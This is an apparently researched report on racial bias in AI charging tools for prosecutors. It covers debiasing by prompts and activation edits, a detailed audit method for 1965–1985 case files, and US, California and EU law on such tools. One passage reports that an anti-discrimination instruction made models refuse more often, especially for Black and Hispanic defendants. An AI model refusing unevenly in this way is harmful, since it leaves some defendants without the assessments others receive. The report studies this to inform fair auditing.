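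### Telling a model to ignore race

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 2.0 model to make a range of decisions about people, including decisions on loans and parole. The differences between groups shrank when they told the model that discrimination was illegal and that it should ignore protected characteristics such as race.

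The instruction worked less well on other models. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked three models whether each of 1,000 defendants from the Broward County COMPAS data would commit another crime within two years, then repeated the question with the instruction added. According to the records, about 48% of the defendants had reoffended, and all three models initially predicted a higher share.

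With the instruction, the number of people Llama 3.2 predicted would reoffend fell sharply, and its accuracy dropped for almost every group. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants. The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants.

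Llama's result shows how a simple audit could mislead an office. If a model predicts that almost nobody will reoffend, the racial gap in its predictions must be small. The audit would show an improvement even though the model had nearly stopped distinguishing between defendants. The equivalent in a charging tool would be a prompt that made it recommend dismissal for nearly everyone.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found a related problem by comparing instructions with real redaction. They wrote 65 scenarios, such as a decision on a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had versions that varied the person's race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. They then measured how much the log odds of a model answering "yes" differed between each full version and the redacted one.

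Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the average distance from 3.85 to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, often by making "yes" more likely. The remaining racial bias in these scenarios favoured Black people, so the experiment is evidence about whether instructions work but not about who would lose in a criminal case.

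Christian and Mazor also let the models send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy can't use information it never receives, so the method works as well as the redaction does. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the option only 24% of the time, and a third of those redacted questions still contained gendered pronouns. A program that redacts every report before the model sees it would be more dependable.

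Some evidence suggests that newer models follow such instructions better. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which tested for bias by background, gender and age, found the instructions considerably more effective in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5. It also found bias when models made decisions but not when they summarised text, which is mildly encouraging for tools that only summarise. However, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that anti-bias prompts failed once a hiring test included realistic details such as a company's description of its culture.

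### Changing the model's internal activity

That hiring study had more success editing the internal activity that represented race. In difficult settings, racial gaps of up to 7.6% fell below 2.5% in most cases. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reduced bias in Google's Gemma model by 37% to 57% with a similar method, but seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording could alter how the model represented race. An edit that works for charging memos might therefore fail for sentencing arguments.

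Making a model less aware of race is not always the right aim. Sun and colleagues reduced Llama 3's hidden associations by training it to recognise "black" and "white" as races instead of colours.

A model can also retain information about race that doesn't affect its answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name and found no racial bias in the decisions. But the two versions produced different activity inside the models, and amplifying that difference at certain points could reverse almost all the decisions. The researchers could also make a model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its billions of internal numbers. They did this deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect. But a model that passes a racial bias test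 might no longer pass after a prosecutor's office fine-tunes it on old charging decisions.

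## What would an audit of such a dataset have to check?

Suppose a county prosecutor's office has scanned its case files from 1965 to 1985 and wants to fine-tune a model on them to draft charging memos from new police reports. Before deciding whether to use the files, the office could audit them for errors, gaps and disparities.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known template for describing a dataset. A datasheet is similar to the sheet that lists an electronic component's operating limits and test results. The dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what people should not use it for, and who maintains it. An early version had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues spread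 them across the other sections. An audit can likewise include questions about race in each of its sections.

Gebru and colleagues warn, however, that a completed datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that its labels measure what they are supposed to. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public datasets was most complete on uses and least complete on how people had collected and processed the data. Those last questions matter most for old case files, and the office can answer them only by checking the files against other sources.

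### Intended use

The office should write down what the model is for before anyone opens a file. "Drafting charging memos" is too vague because it could describe a model that recommends a charge, which would learn from the charges in the old files, or one that only arranges the facts under headings, which wouldn't need those charges.

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) has a template for this step. It covers the intended uses, the uses to rule out and why, two or three typical examples of the data, the people consulted, and how the creators settled conflicts among those people. For a charging model, the people consulted should include defence lawyers, who would notice different problems than prosecutors would.

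Developers often start from whatever data they already have. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) contrast this with archives, which start from a mission statement and then look for material that fits it. An office that worked this way would ask which documents could teach a model good charging practice. It might choose 500 recent memos that experienced lawyers had reviewed, and never need the old files.

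### Who made the records and why

For each type of document, the auditor should note who wrote it, who read it and what the writer was trying to achieve. A police officer, for example, writes a report partly to justify an arrest, and a prosecutor writes a memo partly to justify a charge to a supervisor. Reading 50 complete files from each five-year period would be a reasonable start.

Retired staff can explain things that aren't recorded in the files. If the chief prosecutor in 1972 had ordered staff to charge every heroin case as intent to distribute, the charges from that year would reflect the order more than the evidence. A model trained on them would learn the charging pattern, with nothing in the data to show that it came from a policy.

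Jo and Gebru distinguish two kinds of bias that exist before anyone collects data. Historical bias is real inequality that the data reflect accurately. Representational bias is a mismatch between what happened and what people recorded, kept or digitised. The office can reduce representational bias by finding lost files, but even a complete set would still contain the historical bias.

### Which cases are missing

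Court dockets and jail booking logs often list cases whose files no longer exist. The auditor can draw a random sample of case numbers from those lists and count how many files survive for each year, race and outcome.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 arrests from the booking log includes 600 convictions and 400 dismissals. The office finds 540 of the conviction files and only 120 of the dismissal files, so dismissals make up 40% of the cases but 18% of the surviving files. An auditor could restore the original proportions by counting each surviving dismissal 3.3 times and each surviving conviction 1.1 times. This works only if the surviving dismissals resemble the lost ones. They would not if the office kept dismissed files only when it expected to charge the person again.

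Sometimes a file survives but a fact is missing from it. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), Rehavi and Starr followed 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. Criminal history was missing for about 10% of them, mostly because prosecutors never charged them or courts never convicted them. Rehavi and Starr filled each gap with the history of another man of the same race, age group, marital status and arrest offence.

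The researchers then tested the most extreme assumptions. Among men with missing histories, they gave every Black man the longest possible record and every white man the shortest, then did the reverse. The racial gap in the median sentence, which was about 9% in the main analysis, ranged from 5% to 11%, so the missing histories could not fully account for it. An office could run the same test on its own missing data. If the disparity appeared under one extreme and vanished under the other, the office could not tell from its files whether the disparity existed.

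### How race was recorded

An officer may have judged a suspect's race by sight, while a probation officer may have asked. The auditor should find out who recorded race on each form, which categories the form offered, and when those categories changed. Jo and Gebru point out that official categories change over time. The 1860 census offered White, Black and Mulatto, and the 1890 census had eight options. The federal government introduced standard racial and ethnic categories for its statistics in 1977, so a local office's forms may have changed in the middle of this period.

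A simple check is to compare the race recorded for a few hundred people across the several documents in which each appears. In Rehavi and Starr's data, 94% of the men identified as Hispanic in the sentencing records were listed as white in the arrest records, so the problem in the 1970s prison tables had not gone away.

If two documents record a person's race differently, the auditor should keep both entries. Jo and Gebru suggest that when people document discrimination, how society perceived someone can matter more than how that person identified. For a charging decision, the relevant entry is probably the one in the police report, because the prosecutor read it. If the auditor estimates ethnicity from surnames, the estimate should go in a separate column with its error rate.

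### What each label measures

Rehavi and Starr give an example of how much a charge can leave out. Police find a gun in the car a man used to get to a burglary. A federal prosecutor can allege that he carried a firearm during a violent crime, which adds at least five years to his sentence. A lenient prosecutor can ignore the gun and charge only burglary. Anyone who later reads "burglary" as a description of what the man did will think there was no gun.

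An auditor has to establish at what stage of the case each charge was recorded, because prosecutors can change charges as a case proceeds. In the cases Rehavi and Starr studied, the most serious initial charge and the most serious final charge were the same about 85% of the time. They could differ much more often in a county that bargained heavily over charges. A model trained on final charges would learn to suggest negotiated charges as initial ones.

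Labels can also be wrong. Rehavi and Starr used court records to work out which convictions carried a mandatory minimum sentence, and identified minimums in 7.5% of cases. The Sentencing Commission's more reliable data put the figure at 14.7%. The court records named the section of the law but often omitted the detail that triggered the minimum, so Rehavi and Starr cautiously assumed that no minimum applied.

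To measure this kind of error, two lawyers could independently reread 200 files, with the defendant's race and the recorded charge hidden, and write down the charge the facts support. If the lawyers agreed with each other in 90% of cases but with the recorded charges in only 60%, those charges would often not match the facts. If the lawyers seldom agreed with each other, the files would probably contain too few facts to train a model to choose a charge.

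### Which law no longer applies

A lawyer should mark every statute charged in the files as current, amended, repealed or unconstitutional. In 1972, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance because it was too vague. A 1968 memo that recommended charges under a similar law would be useless as a model today. States have also raised the value at which theft becomes a felony, so a theft correctly charged as a felony in 1975 could be a misdemeanor now.

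Old memos can also rely on an outdated rule without citing it. A file from 1965 may treat a confession as admissible although nobody warned the suspect of his rights, because the *Miranda* decision came a year later. Every file in this collection predates *Batson*, so notes on jury selection may describe practices that the courts now forbid. Legal databases can flag an overruled opinion, but a person has to look for outdated reasoning that cites no case.

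Some precedents are still valid but need a warning. Justin Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, started the Citing Slavery Project, a database of modern legal opinions that cite cases about enslaved people. The older cases include disputes over wills, hired labour and sales, and lawyers cite them for ordinary points of civil law. Simard told Defender Network that some judges who cite them don't mention that the case involved a human being.

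Simard doesn't think that dropping the citations would be enough. One proposal is to add wording to the standard legal citation guide that would tell readers when an enslaved person was at issue in a case. The office could similarly put a note beside the citation to each older authority in its memos. The cases involving enslaved people are mostly civil, so few would turn up in charging files. But they show that checking whether a precedent has been overruled doesn't reveal what kind of case it was.

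Language models can help find outdated text. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025), Surani, Suzgun and colleagues used one to search 5.2 million pages of property records in Santa Clara County, California, for racial covenants. These clauses barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948 and Congress made them illegal in 1968, but they remained in the deeds. California now requires counties to find and redact them.

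Keyword searches worked badly because "white" could be a surname or a street name, and because the scans were full of errors. Their false-positive rate was 28.9%. The researchers fine-tuned an open model on hand-labelled pages, and on their test pages it found 99% of the covenants with no false positives. The full search took six days and cost $258. Doing it by hand would have taken one employee almost ten years and cost about $1.4 million.

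The 99% figure may be slightly too high. According to *LLM Rights Historical Wrongs*, the researchers used keywords to choose the pages for training and validation. If the final test pages were chosen the same way, the figure leaves out any covenant that contains none of those keywords. The county's lawyers reviewed every finding the model made, and the county kept the original deeds as a historical record.

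A similar search could find repealed statutes, slurs or explicit remarks about race in the office's files, since these, like racial covenants, appear in the text of individual documents. But finding unequal plea offers requires comparing many cases.

### Disparities at each stage

The auditor should count how many people of each race reached each stage (arrest, release, charge, plea, conviction and sentence). Deciding what to hold constant when comparing the groups is harder, and an auditor can easily hold too much constant.

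Return to the office that charged felonies against 60% of Black arrestees and 40% of white arrestees who had behaved identically. Suppose judges then gave everyone with a felony charge 5 years and everyone else 1 year. The average sentences are

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 years for Black arrestees

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 years for white arrestees

The gap is 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. Now suppose the auditor adjusts for the charge, which sounds like a fair way to compare like with like. Black and white people with felony charges both got 5 years, and those without both got 1 year. Within each charge the gap is zero. A regression on these files would give

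sentence = 1 + 4 × felony + 0 × race

and the auditor would report no racial difference in sentencing. That is a correct answer to the question of whether judges treated people with the same charge alike. But all the discrimination happened when prosecutors chose the charge, and the adjustment removed it from view. If the office approved the files on this basis, the model would learn to charge Black arrestees more harshly.

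Many real studies have had this weakness. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) criticised earlier research for holding constant the sentence that the guidelines recommend, known as the "presumptive sentence". That sentence depends on the charge, the plea deal and the facts the two sides agreed on, so the estimate leaves out any disparity in those decisions.

Rehavi and Starr avoided the problem by starting from the arrest. They linked records from the US Marshals, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission, covering Black and white male citizens arrested between 2006 and 2008. Their main analysis left out drug and immigration cases. They compared men arrested for the same offence, using 134 offence categories, and then controlled for other facts in stages.

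| Facts held constant | How much longer the median Black sentence was |
|---|---|
| Arrest offence and whether there were several suspects | 34% |
| The above and criminal history | 13% |
| The above and age, education and federal district | 9% |
| The above and the severity of the first charges | 4% |

Differences in arrest offence and criminal history explained most of the original gap. About 9% remained, and adding the prosecutor's charges cut that roughly in half, so a study that started with the charges would have missed about half of the unexplained gap.

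The most important charging decision was whether to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum. Prosecutors brought one against 7.5% of white arrestees and, by Rehavi and Starr's estimate, 12.4% of comparable Black arrestees, whose odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high. When Rehavi and Starr used the Sentencing Commission's more accurate record of which final convictions carried a minimum, the remaining gap fell to 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

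An auditor can copy this method by first reporting the disparity while controlling only for the facts known at arrest, then controlling for later decisions one at a time to see when the disparity shrinks. The percentages come from federal cases in the 2000s, so they are weak evidence about a county office in 1975. The method also requires records of arrests that did not lead to prosecution, so the auditor has to search for missing files first.

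The arrest offence can also be biased. If officers described the same behaviour as more serious when the suspect was Black, controlling for the arrest offence would hide that bias. Rehavi and Starr think this would probably make their estimate too small.

### Records that begin with a police stop

Records of arrests and stops also omit everyone the police saw and left alone. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) explains how this omission can hide bias or even reverse its apparent direction. In the paper's example, officers stop white people only for serious crimes but stop Black people whatever they are doing.

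Suppose, using invented numbers, that police see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people, and 100 in each group are committing a serious crime. Police stop all 200. They also stop 300 Black people who are doing nothing serious. They use force in half of the serious cases and a tenth of the other stops.

Among all the people they saw, police used force against 80 Black people and 50 white people, and they would have left the extra 30 Black people alone if they had been white. Yet police appear much rougher with white people in the records, which show force against 50 of the 100 white people stopped (50%) and 80 of the 400 Black people stopped (20%). Adding more details about each stop often can't fix this comparison, because the records leave out the people police saw but didn't stop.

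Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. The usual method implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, but the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020), a separate analysis of the same city's data, suggested that the usual method could understate the effect of race on police violence by a factor of ten or more.

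The direction of the bias is better established than its size, because the corrected figures depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. One is that police never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person go. Another concerns the share of minority stops that happened only because of race, which Knox and colleagues took from earlier research. They put it at 32% for comparisons involving Black people, but a *Corrigendum* (2026) disclosed that a coding error had set it to 35%. The correction changed some estimates slightly but not the conclusions.

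Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that a prosecutor's files can still be useful for finding discrimination even if the arrests were biased, because different people make the arrest and charging decisions. The officer sees the suspect's race before the arrest, and the prosecutor learns of it afterwards. An auditor can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have charged the same arrested person if the report had given a different race.

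Their method assumes that the researcher has accounted for everything that influenced the prosecutor and also differed by race. It fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that are missing from the files, and white suspects' cases had such statements more often. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues responded by challenging the use of this assumption with records that may themselves result from bias.

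For this audit, Gaebler and colleagues have the better argument about the prosecutor's own decisions, provided the files contain what the prosecutor saw. That condition is hard to meet for files from 1970, when a prosecutor might have telephoned the arresting officer and written nothing down. If police arrested Black suspects on weaker evidence, as Petersilia suspected in California, and the files don't show this, prosecutors could have treated Black suspects more harshly even where charging rates were equal.

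### How many cases the comparison needs

A small set of files, like a small output audit, can miss a real disparity. For the same 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, an auditor who compares two groups of defendants needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

cases in each group, where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the gap. The 16 comes from the requirement that the gap be about 2.8 times its standard error. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and doubling that, because both groups' rates are uncertain, gives about 16.

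If about half of all arrestees face felony charges, an auditor needs 1,600 Black and 1,600 white arrestees (16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 for each group) to reliably detect a gap of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 400 of each. With 100 of each, the auditor could reliably detect only a gap of 20 points or more.

Dividing the files into categories increases the number of people the auditor needs. Checking ten types of offence separately for a 5-point gap would take 16,000 people in each group. Extra white arrestees can partly make up for a shortage of Black arrestees, but with fewer than about 800 Black arrestees, no number of white arrestees would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. The rule also assumes a simple comparison of rates, and holding other facts constant usually requires more cases.

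Language models cannot yet explain this reliably. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence* (2026), Komarla tested a tool that uses 95,000 state prison records to write reports on racial disparities in sentencing. The reports are for lawyers to use under California's Racial Justice Act. Komarla founded Redo.io, the nonprofit that built the tool. Ordinary software calculates the statistics, because language models often get such calculations wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then explains the results.

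People with training in statistics and GPT-5-mini itself each graded 30 reports on a scale from 0 to 1. The people gave an overall score of 0.76, and the model gave 0.71. The reports were weakest on sample size, which the people scored at about 0.6 and the model at about 0.5. They usually stated how many people were in each group but didn't explain how a small number affected the result. One comparison of Black and white prisoners produced an odds ratio of 0.48 for drug crimes, with a margin of error from 0.09 to 2.38. Black prisoners' odds could have been anywhere from less than a tenth of white prisoners' odds to more than double them, so a lawyer who quoted only the 0.48 would mislead a court.

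The reports got a perfect score for attributing disparities to the system and not to any group's inherent criminality, but the score is less impressive because the prompt told the model to do so. This attribution is also an assumption about causes that prison records can't test. The records leave out dismissed charges, misdemeanours and every sentence that didn't involve prison, so an analysis of them starts near the end of the case and can miss disparities in charging.

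The office could sensibly divide the work the same way, using ordinary software for the calculations and a model for a first draft of the explanation. A statistician should then check the draft's statements about uncertainty.

### Proxies for race

To look for proxies, the auditor can remove names and stated race from the files, then train a simple program to guess race from what remains, as in the redaction tests. Removing one kind of detail at a time shows which details help the program most. The auditor should then check whether those details also predict the charge when the legally relevant facts are held constant. A street name that reveals race but is unrelated to charging is less of a worry than one that predicts both race and the charge.

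Addresses are likely to be a strong proxy for race in files this old. Surani and colleagues estimate that racial covenants applied to one in four properties in Santa Clara County in 1950. Where such covenants had kept Black families out of whole developments, a suspect's street could reveal his race almost as clearly as the box on the form.

Neighbourhoods also change. A model could learn from 1970s files that people arrested in a certain district usually faced felony charges, and apply that pattern to whoever lives there now. An audit should therefore compare the old files with both the census from their period and the current one, because testing only whether addresses predict race today would miss this problem.

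### Testing the trained model

If the files pass these checks, the office can train a trial version of the model, but shouldn't use it on real cases yet. It should first run the same output audit on the trial version and the untrained version, using current police reports. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a disparity came from the old files or was already in the model.

Suppose the original model recommends felony charges in 55% of the reports about Black suspects and 54% of the matching reports about white suspects. After fine-tuning, the figures are 62% and 55%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 7, so the files probably added about 6 points to it. Training results depend partly on chance, such as the random order in which the model sees the files, so the office should train several copies and check that the gap grows in most of them.

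The office should decide in advance how large a gap it will accept. It should also test whether the model still recommends dismissal when a report has a serious legal flaw, since a model trained on files with few dismissals could learn not to recommend them.

Old case files contain confidential information about victims, witnesses and children, and a datasheet includes a question about whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. The auditor can give the model the opening lines of an old report and see whether it completes them with real names. If it does, the office should let only the small group with access to the files use the model.

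### The decision

Even a thorough audit leaves important questions open. Rehavi and Starr had unusually good data, but they still explained in Nieman Watchdog that statistics like theirs can't prove deliberate or unconscious discrimination. Some unrecorded difference between the cases could always explain a disparity. An audit that finds no disparity also can't prove that every decision was fair. No audit can recover facts that nobody wrote down, count the crimes that police never discovered, determine how much a past conviction ought to matter, or reveal what the model learned in pretraining, before it was given the office's files.

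The office therefore has to decide under uncertainty, and should put its reasons in writing. Jo and Gebru describe how the Hoover Archives at Stanford make a similar choice. Committees set the mission and the collection policy. Professional curators then judge each collection, and may discard individual documents for privacy or irrelevance. Archives keep a record of these decisions, including what they turned away. A prosecutor's office could similarly require someone besides the person who wants the tool to approve the data.

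The office would probably be right to reject files from 1965 to 1985 for a model that recommends charges. Their labels record decisions made under different statutes, many dismissals are likely to be missing, and the office has newer files that avoid at least the first problem. It would need strong evidence to choose the old ones. If the audit couldn't measure the racial disparity because race was missing or the groups were too small, that would be another reason to reject the files, not evidence that there was no disparity.

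A restricted use could still make sense, such as training a program to sort the office's scanned pages into police reports, court orders and letters, since the charge would play no part in that task. The written decision should name the permitted task and the person responsible, and require a new audit before anyone uses the files for anything else.

Rejecting the files for training is no reason to destroy them. They may be the only evidence of how a prosecutor's office once treated people, and a defendant or a historian may need them. Santa Clara County kept the originals of the deeds it redacted, and a prosecutor's office can likewise archive the files it excludes from training.

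## What does the law require of those who build and use these tools?

A prosecutor's office might break no American law by training a model on its old files without the audit described above. If the model then led to harsher charges against Black defendants, their chances of successfully challenging those charges would depend on the state. Under the US Constitution, a defendant has to prove that somebody meant to discriminate, but in California, evidence that prosecutors treated similar people of different races differently can be enough.

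### Proving purpose under the Constitution

In 1978, a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers used the Baldus study to argue that his death sentence violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the study's statistics were valid but still ruled against him, five to four. McCleskey had to prove that "the decisionmakers in his case acted with discriminatory purpose", and he had no evidence about his own prosecutor or jury.

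McCleskey also argued that Georgia had discriminated by keeping a death penalty law that worked this way. The Court replied that a legislature has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not if it knows of the harm and acts merely "in spite of" it.

Courts accept statistics as proof of intent in some other cases, including those about hiring and jury selection, but the Court thought death sentences were different. An employer's hiring figures reflect only its own decisions, based on a limited set of qualifications, while Georgia's figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each free to consider anything relevant about the crime and the defendant. Jurors can't be made to explain their verdicts, and the Court didn't want prosecutors to have to defend their decisions years later. It also worried that defendants could make the same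 argument about other punishments, other minority groups and even gender. It suggested that McCleskey's arguments belonged in legislatures.

### Applying the test to software

The office described earlier uses a model that recommends felony charges for 60% of Black arrestees and 40% of white arrestees who behaved identically. A model has no purpose in the legal sense. The prosecutor who accepts its draft may not know about the gap, and the official who bought it may only have wanted to save time. Even if an audit had revealed the gap and the office had kept using the tool, a court could find that it acted in spite of the harm rather than because of it. An equal protection claim against the vendor would usually fail because the guarantee restricts governments, not private companies.

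Some of the Court's reasoning fits software badly, though. One model's recommendations come from a single source, as an employer's hiring decisions do, rather than from hundreds of juries. Anyone with access to the model can also rerun a defendant's own police report with only the race changed. If the recommendation usually dropped from a felony to a misdemeanour, the defendant would have evidence about their own case, which McCleskey lacked. That evidence still wouldn't show that any person intended the result. The defendant might instead argue that the tool classifies people by race, because courts apply strict scrutiny to explicit racial classifications without requiring proof of hostility. That argument seems to be untested for a model that merely reads a suspect's race in a report.

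It is also hard for defendants to get access to the government's files. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a crack cocaine case, the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution must first produce some evidence that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race. Only then can they demand the files, which could include records of what a drafting tool recommended.

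### California's Racial Justice Act

Stanford Law School's *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination* (2025) describes California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 as a direct response to *McCleskey*. Defendants must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and they have two main ways to do it.

Defendants can show that a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror was biased against them because of race, or used racially discriminatory language in court, "whether or not purposeful". Such language includes coded appeals to racial bias and comparisons with animals. Under the definition, which the California Supreme Court's *People v. Bankston* (2026) sets out in full, it is also relevant if particular words appear disproportionately in cases against people of one race. An office that kept all its AI drafts would have a searchable record of how often the tool called Black and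 white defendants "aggressive". However, the language rule covers what people say in court, so a phrase in an internal charging memo would matter mainly if a lawyer repeated it in court.

The other way is to show a disparity. Chien, Ball and Sundstrom call this test the first of its kind because it doesn't require proof of intent. Defendants who challenge a charge must show that they faced a more serious one than similar people of other races who had done similar things. They must also show that prosecutors in the county more often sought or obtained convictions for more serious offences against people of their race. Prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons. Under amendments passed in 2022, systemic bias must not have influenced those reasons, and the difference between the groups doesn't have to be statistically significant.

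The office with felony rates of 60% and 40% would have trouble under this test, whether its staff or its software produced the gap. "The software recommended it" would be a weak answer if the software had learned from the same unequal charges. The office with 200 heroin arrests is a harder case because it charged everyone by prior record, which looks race-neutral. But a defendant could argue that biased policing had produced the records.

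### How courts have applied the Act

By spring 2026, only four disparity claims had reached a decision and one had succeeded, according to the bill author's statement in the California Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1958* (2026). The committee describes a 2023 case in Contra Costa County, *People v. Windom*, in which prosecutors had charged Black defendants with a gang-related form of murder more often than other defendants and could not give the court a race-neutral reason for the difference.

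Kalra (2026), in *Assembly Bill 1958*, attributes the shortage of decisions partly to difficulty obtaining data. Some prosecutors said that assembling the records would take years, or that their systems didn't record the information. Defence lawyers in the same county also had to fight separately for nearly identical data.

Small numbers are another obstacle, because the Act covers charging within one county. A county that arrests 100 Black people a year on possible felony charges would need 16 years of records to reach the 1,600 needed to detect a 5-point gap reliably, and its charging policy could change several times in that time. The Act doesn't require statistical significance, but a judge still has to decide whether a small difference means anything.

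Appeals courts have also disagreed with defence groups about what evidence a defendant needs to get a hearing. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court required both statistics and examples of similar, nonminority defendants who had faced lesser charges. The Fred T. Korematsu Center has argued that statistics alone should be enough. Its brief cites research that found, after controlling for other factors, that Black defendants were 2.98 times as likely as white defendants to face "special circumstances", which make a murder punishable by death or life without parole.

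A defendant can obtain data more easily than win a claim, because a request for data needs only a "plausible factual foundation" for suspecting a violation. Defend Youth Rights' *Castro v. Superior Court of Kern* (2026) describes an unpublished ruling in which countywide statistics about murder charges and sentences met that standard, so the defence could seek records about plea deals. A bill to make disparity claims easier to prove failed in the state Assembly in May 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1958* (2026) reports 33 votes in favour and 22 against, short of the 41 needed to pass.

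The California Supreme Court first interpreted the state's Racial Justice Act in June 2026. It overturned Anthony Bankston's death sentence because the prosecutor had compared him, a Black man, to a Bengal tiger. It upheld his convictions because it considered "hardcore gang member" a relevant description in a trial about gang killings. In cases decided before 2021, the state can also keep a judgment in place by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that biased language did not contribute to it. Two justices argued that the rulings narrowed the law in ways its text didn't support, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026).

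The tiger comparison shows how an old opinion could cause an AI drafting tool to make a mistake. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Reversal in Racial Justice Act Cases* (2026) notes that the same court had repeatedly approved the comparison as fair comment. The foundation, which filed briefs criticising the Act, thinks the comparison has nothing to do with race. But a model trained on those earlier opinions could suggest it for a closing argument, and a retrieval system could supply the rulings that once allowed it.

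### Federal policy and other states

Federal policy has moved away from standards based on disparate impact, the legal term for a policy harming one racial group more than another, whatever its purpose. Under Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, federal agencies must avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many police departments. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, only the federal government had been able to enforce those provisions. Title VI still forbids intentional discrimination.

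Texas takes a similar approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Colorado's legislature took the opposite approach in 2024, passing a law that counted unlawful disparate impact as "algorithmic discrimination", but in 2025 it postponed the law's start date. In December 2025, the president criticised the Colorado law by name in another executive order and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

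### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act puts more duties on the companies that build such tools, though the main duties don't apply yet. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. For police and prosecutors, these include assessing the reliability of evidence, estimating whether someone will offend again, and profiling people during an investigation. For courts, they include helping a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A tool designed to weigh the evidence for a charge would probably qualify as high-risk, although the Act doesn't list charging memos.

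A tool that only prepares drafts for a person to review may still be high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts some preparatory and narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a vendor cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. They also say that the exemption does not apply where a component's output materially influences the decision in an individual case. A draft that recommends a charge seems likely to have that influence.

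Article 10 of the Act, which covers data, requires much of what a careful audit would check. Providers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from and what the data are supposed to measure. They must look for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. An office's files from 1975 would probably not meet that standard if most of the dismissals were missing.

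These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The high-risk rules for police, prosecutors and courts now apply from 2 December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight among the reasons for the changes. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

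The amendments also widened an exception that matters for measuring racial disparities. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. A new Article 4a lets AI providers and the organisations that use their systems process this information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems can use this exception before 2027.

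### What courts and lawyers must do

American court rules on generative AI mostly apply to court staff or address accuracy. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in July 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on its use. Staff must take reasonable steps to correct false output and remove biased content, and the policy must forbid using AI to discriminate unlawfully. A companion standard covers judges' decisions in cases, but neither it nor the rule governs how prosecutors draft memos.

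Some federal judges have issued their own orders on AI, and general rules already let judges punish lawyers for false filings. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence when no expert explains it in court. The rule would cover evidence at trial, but not a memo that led to the charge.

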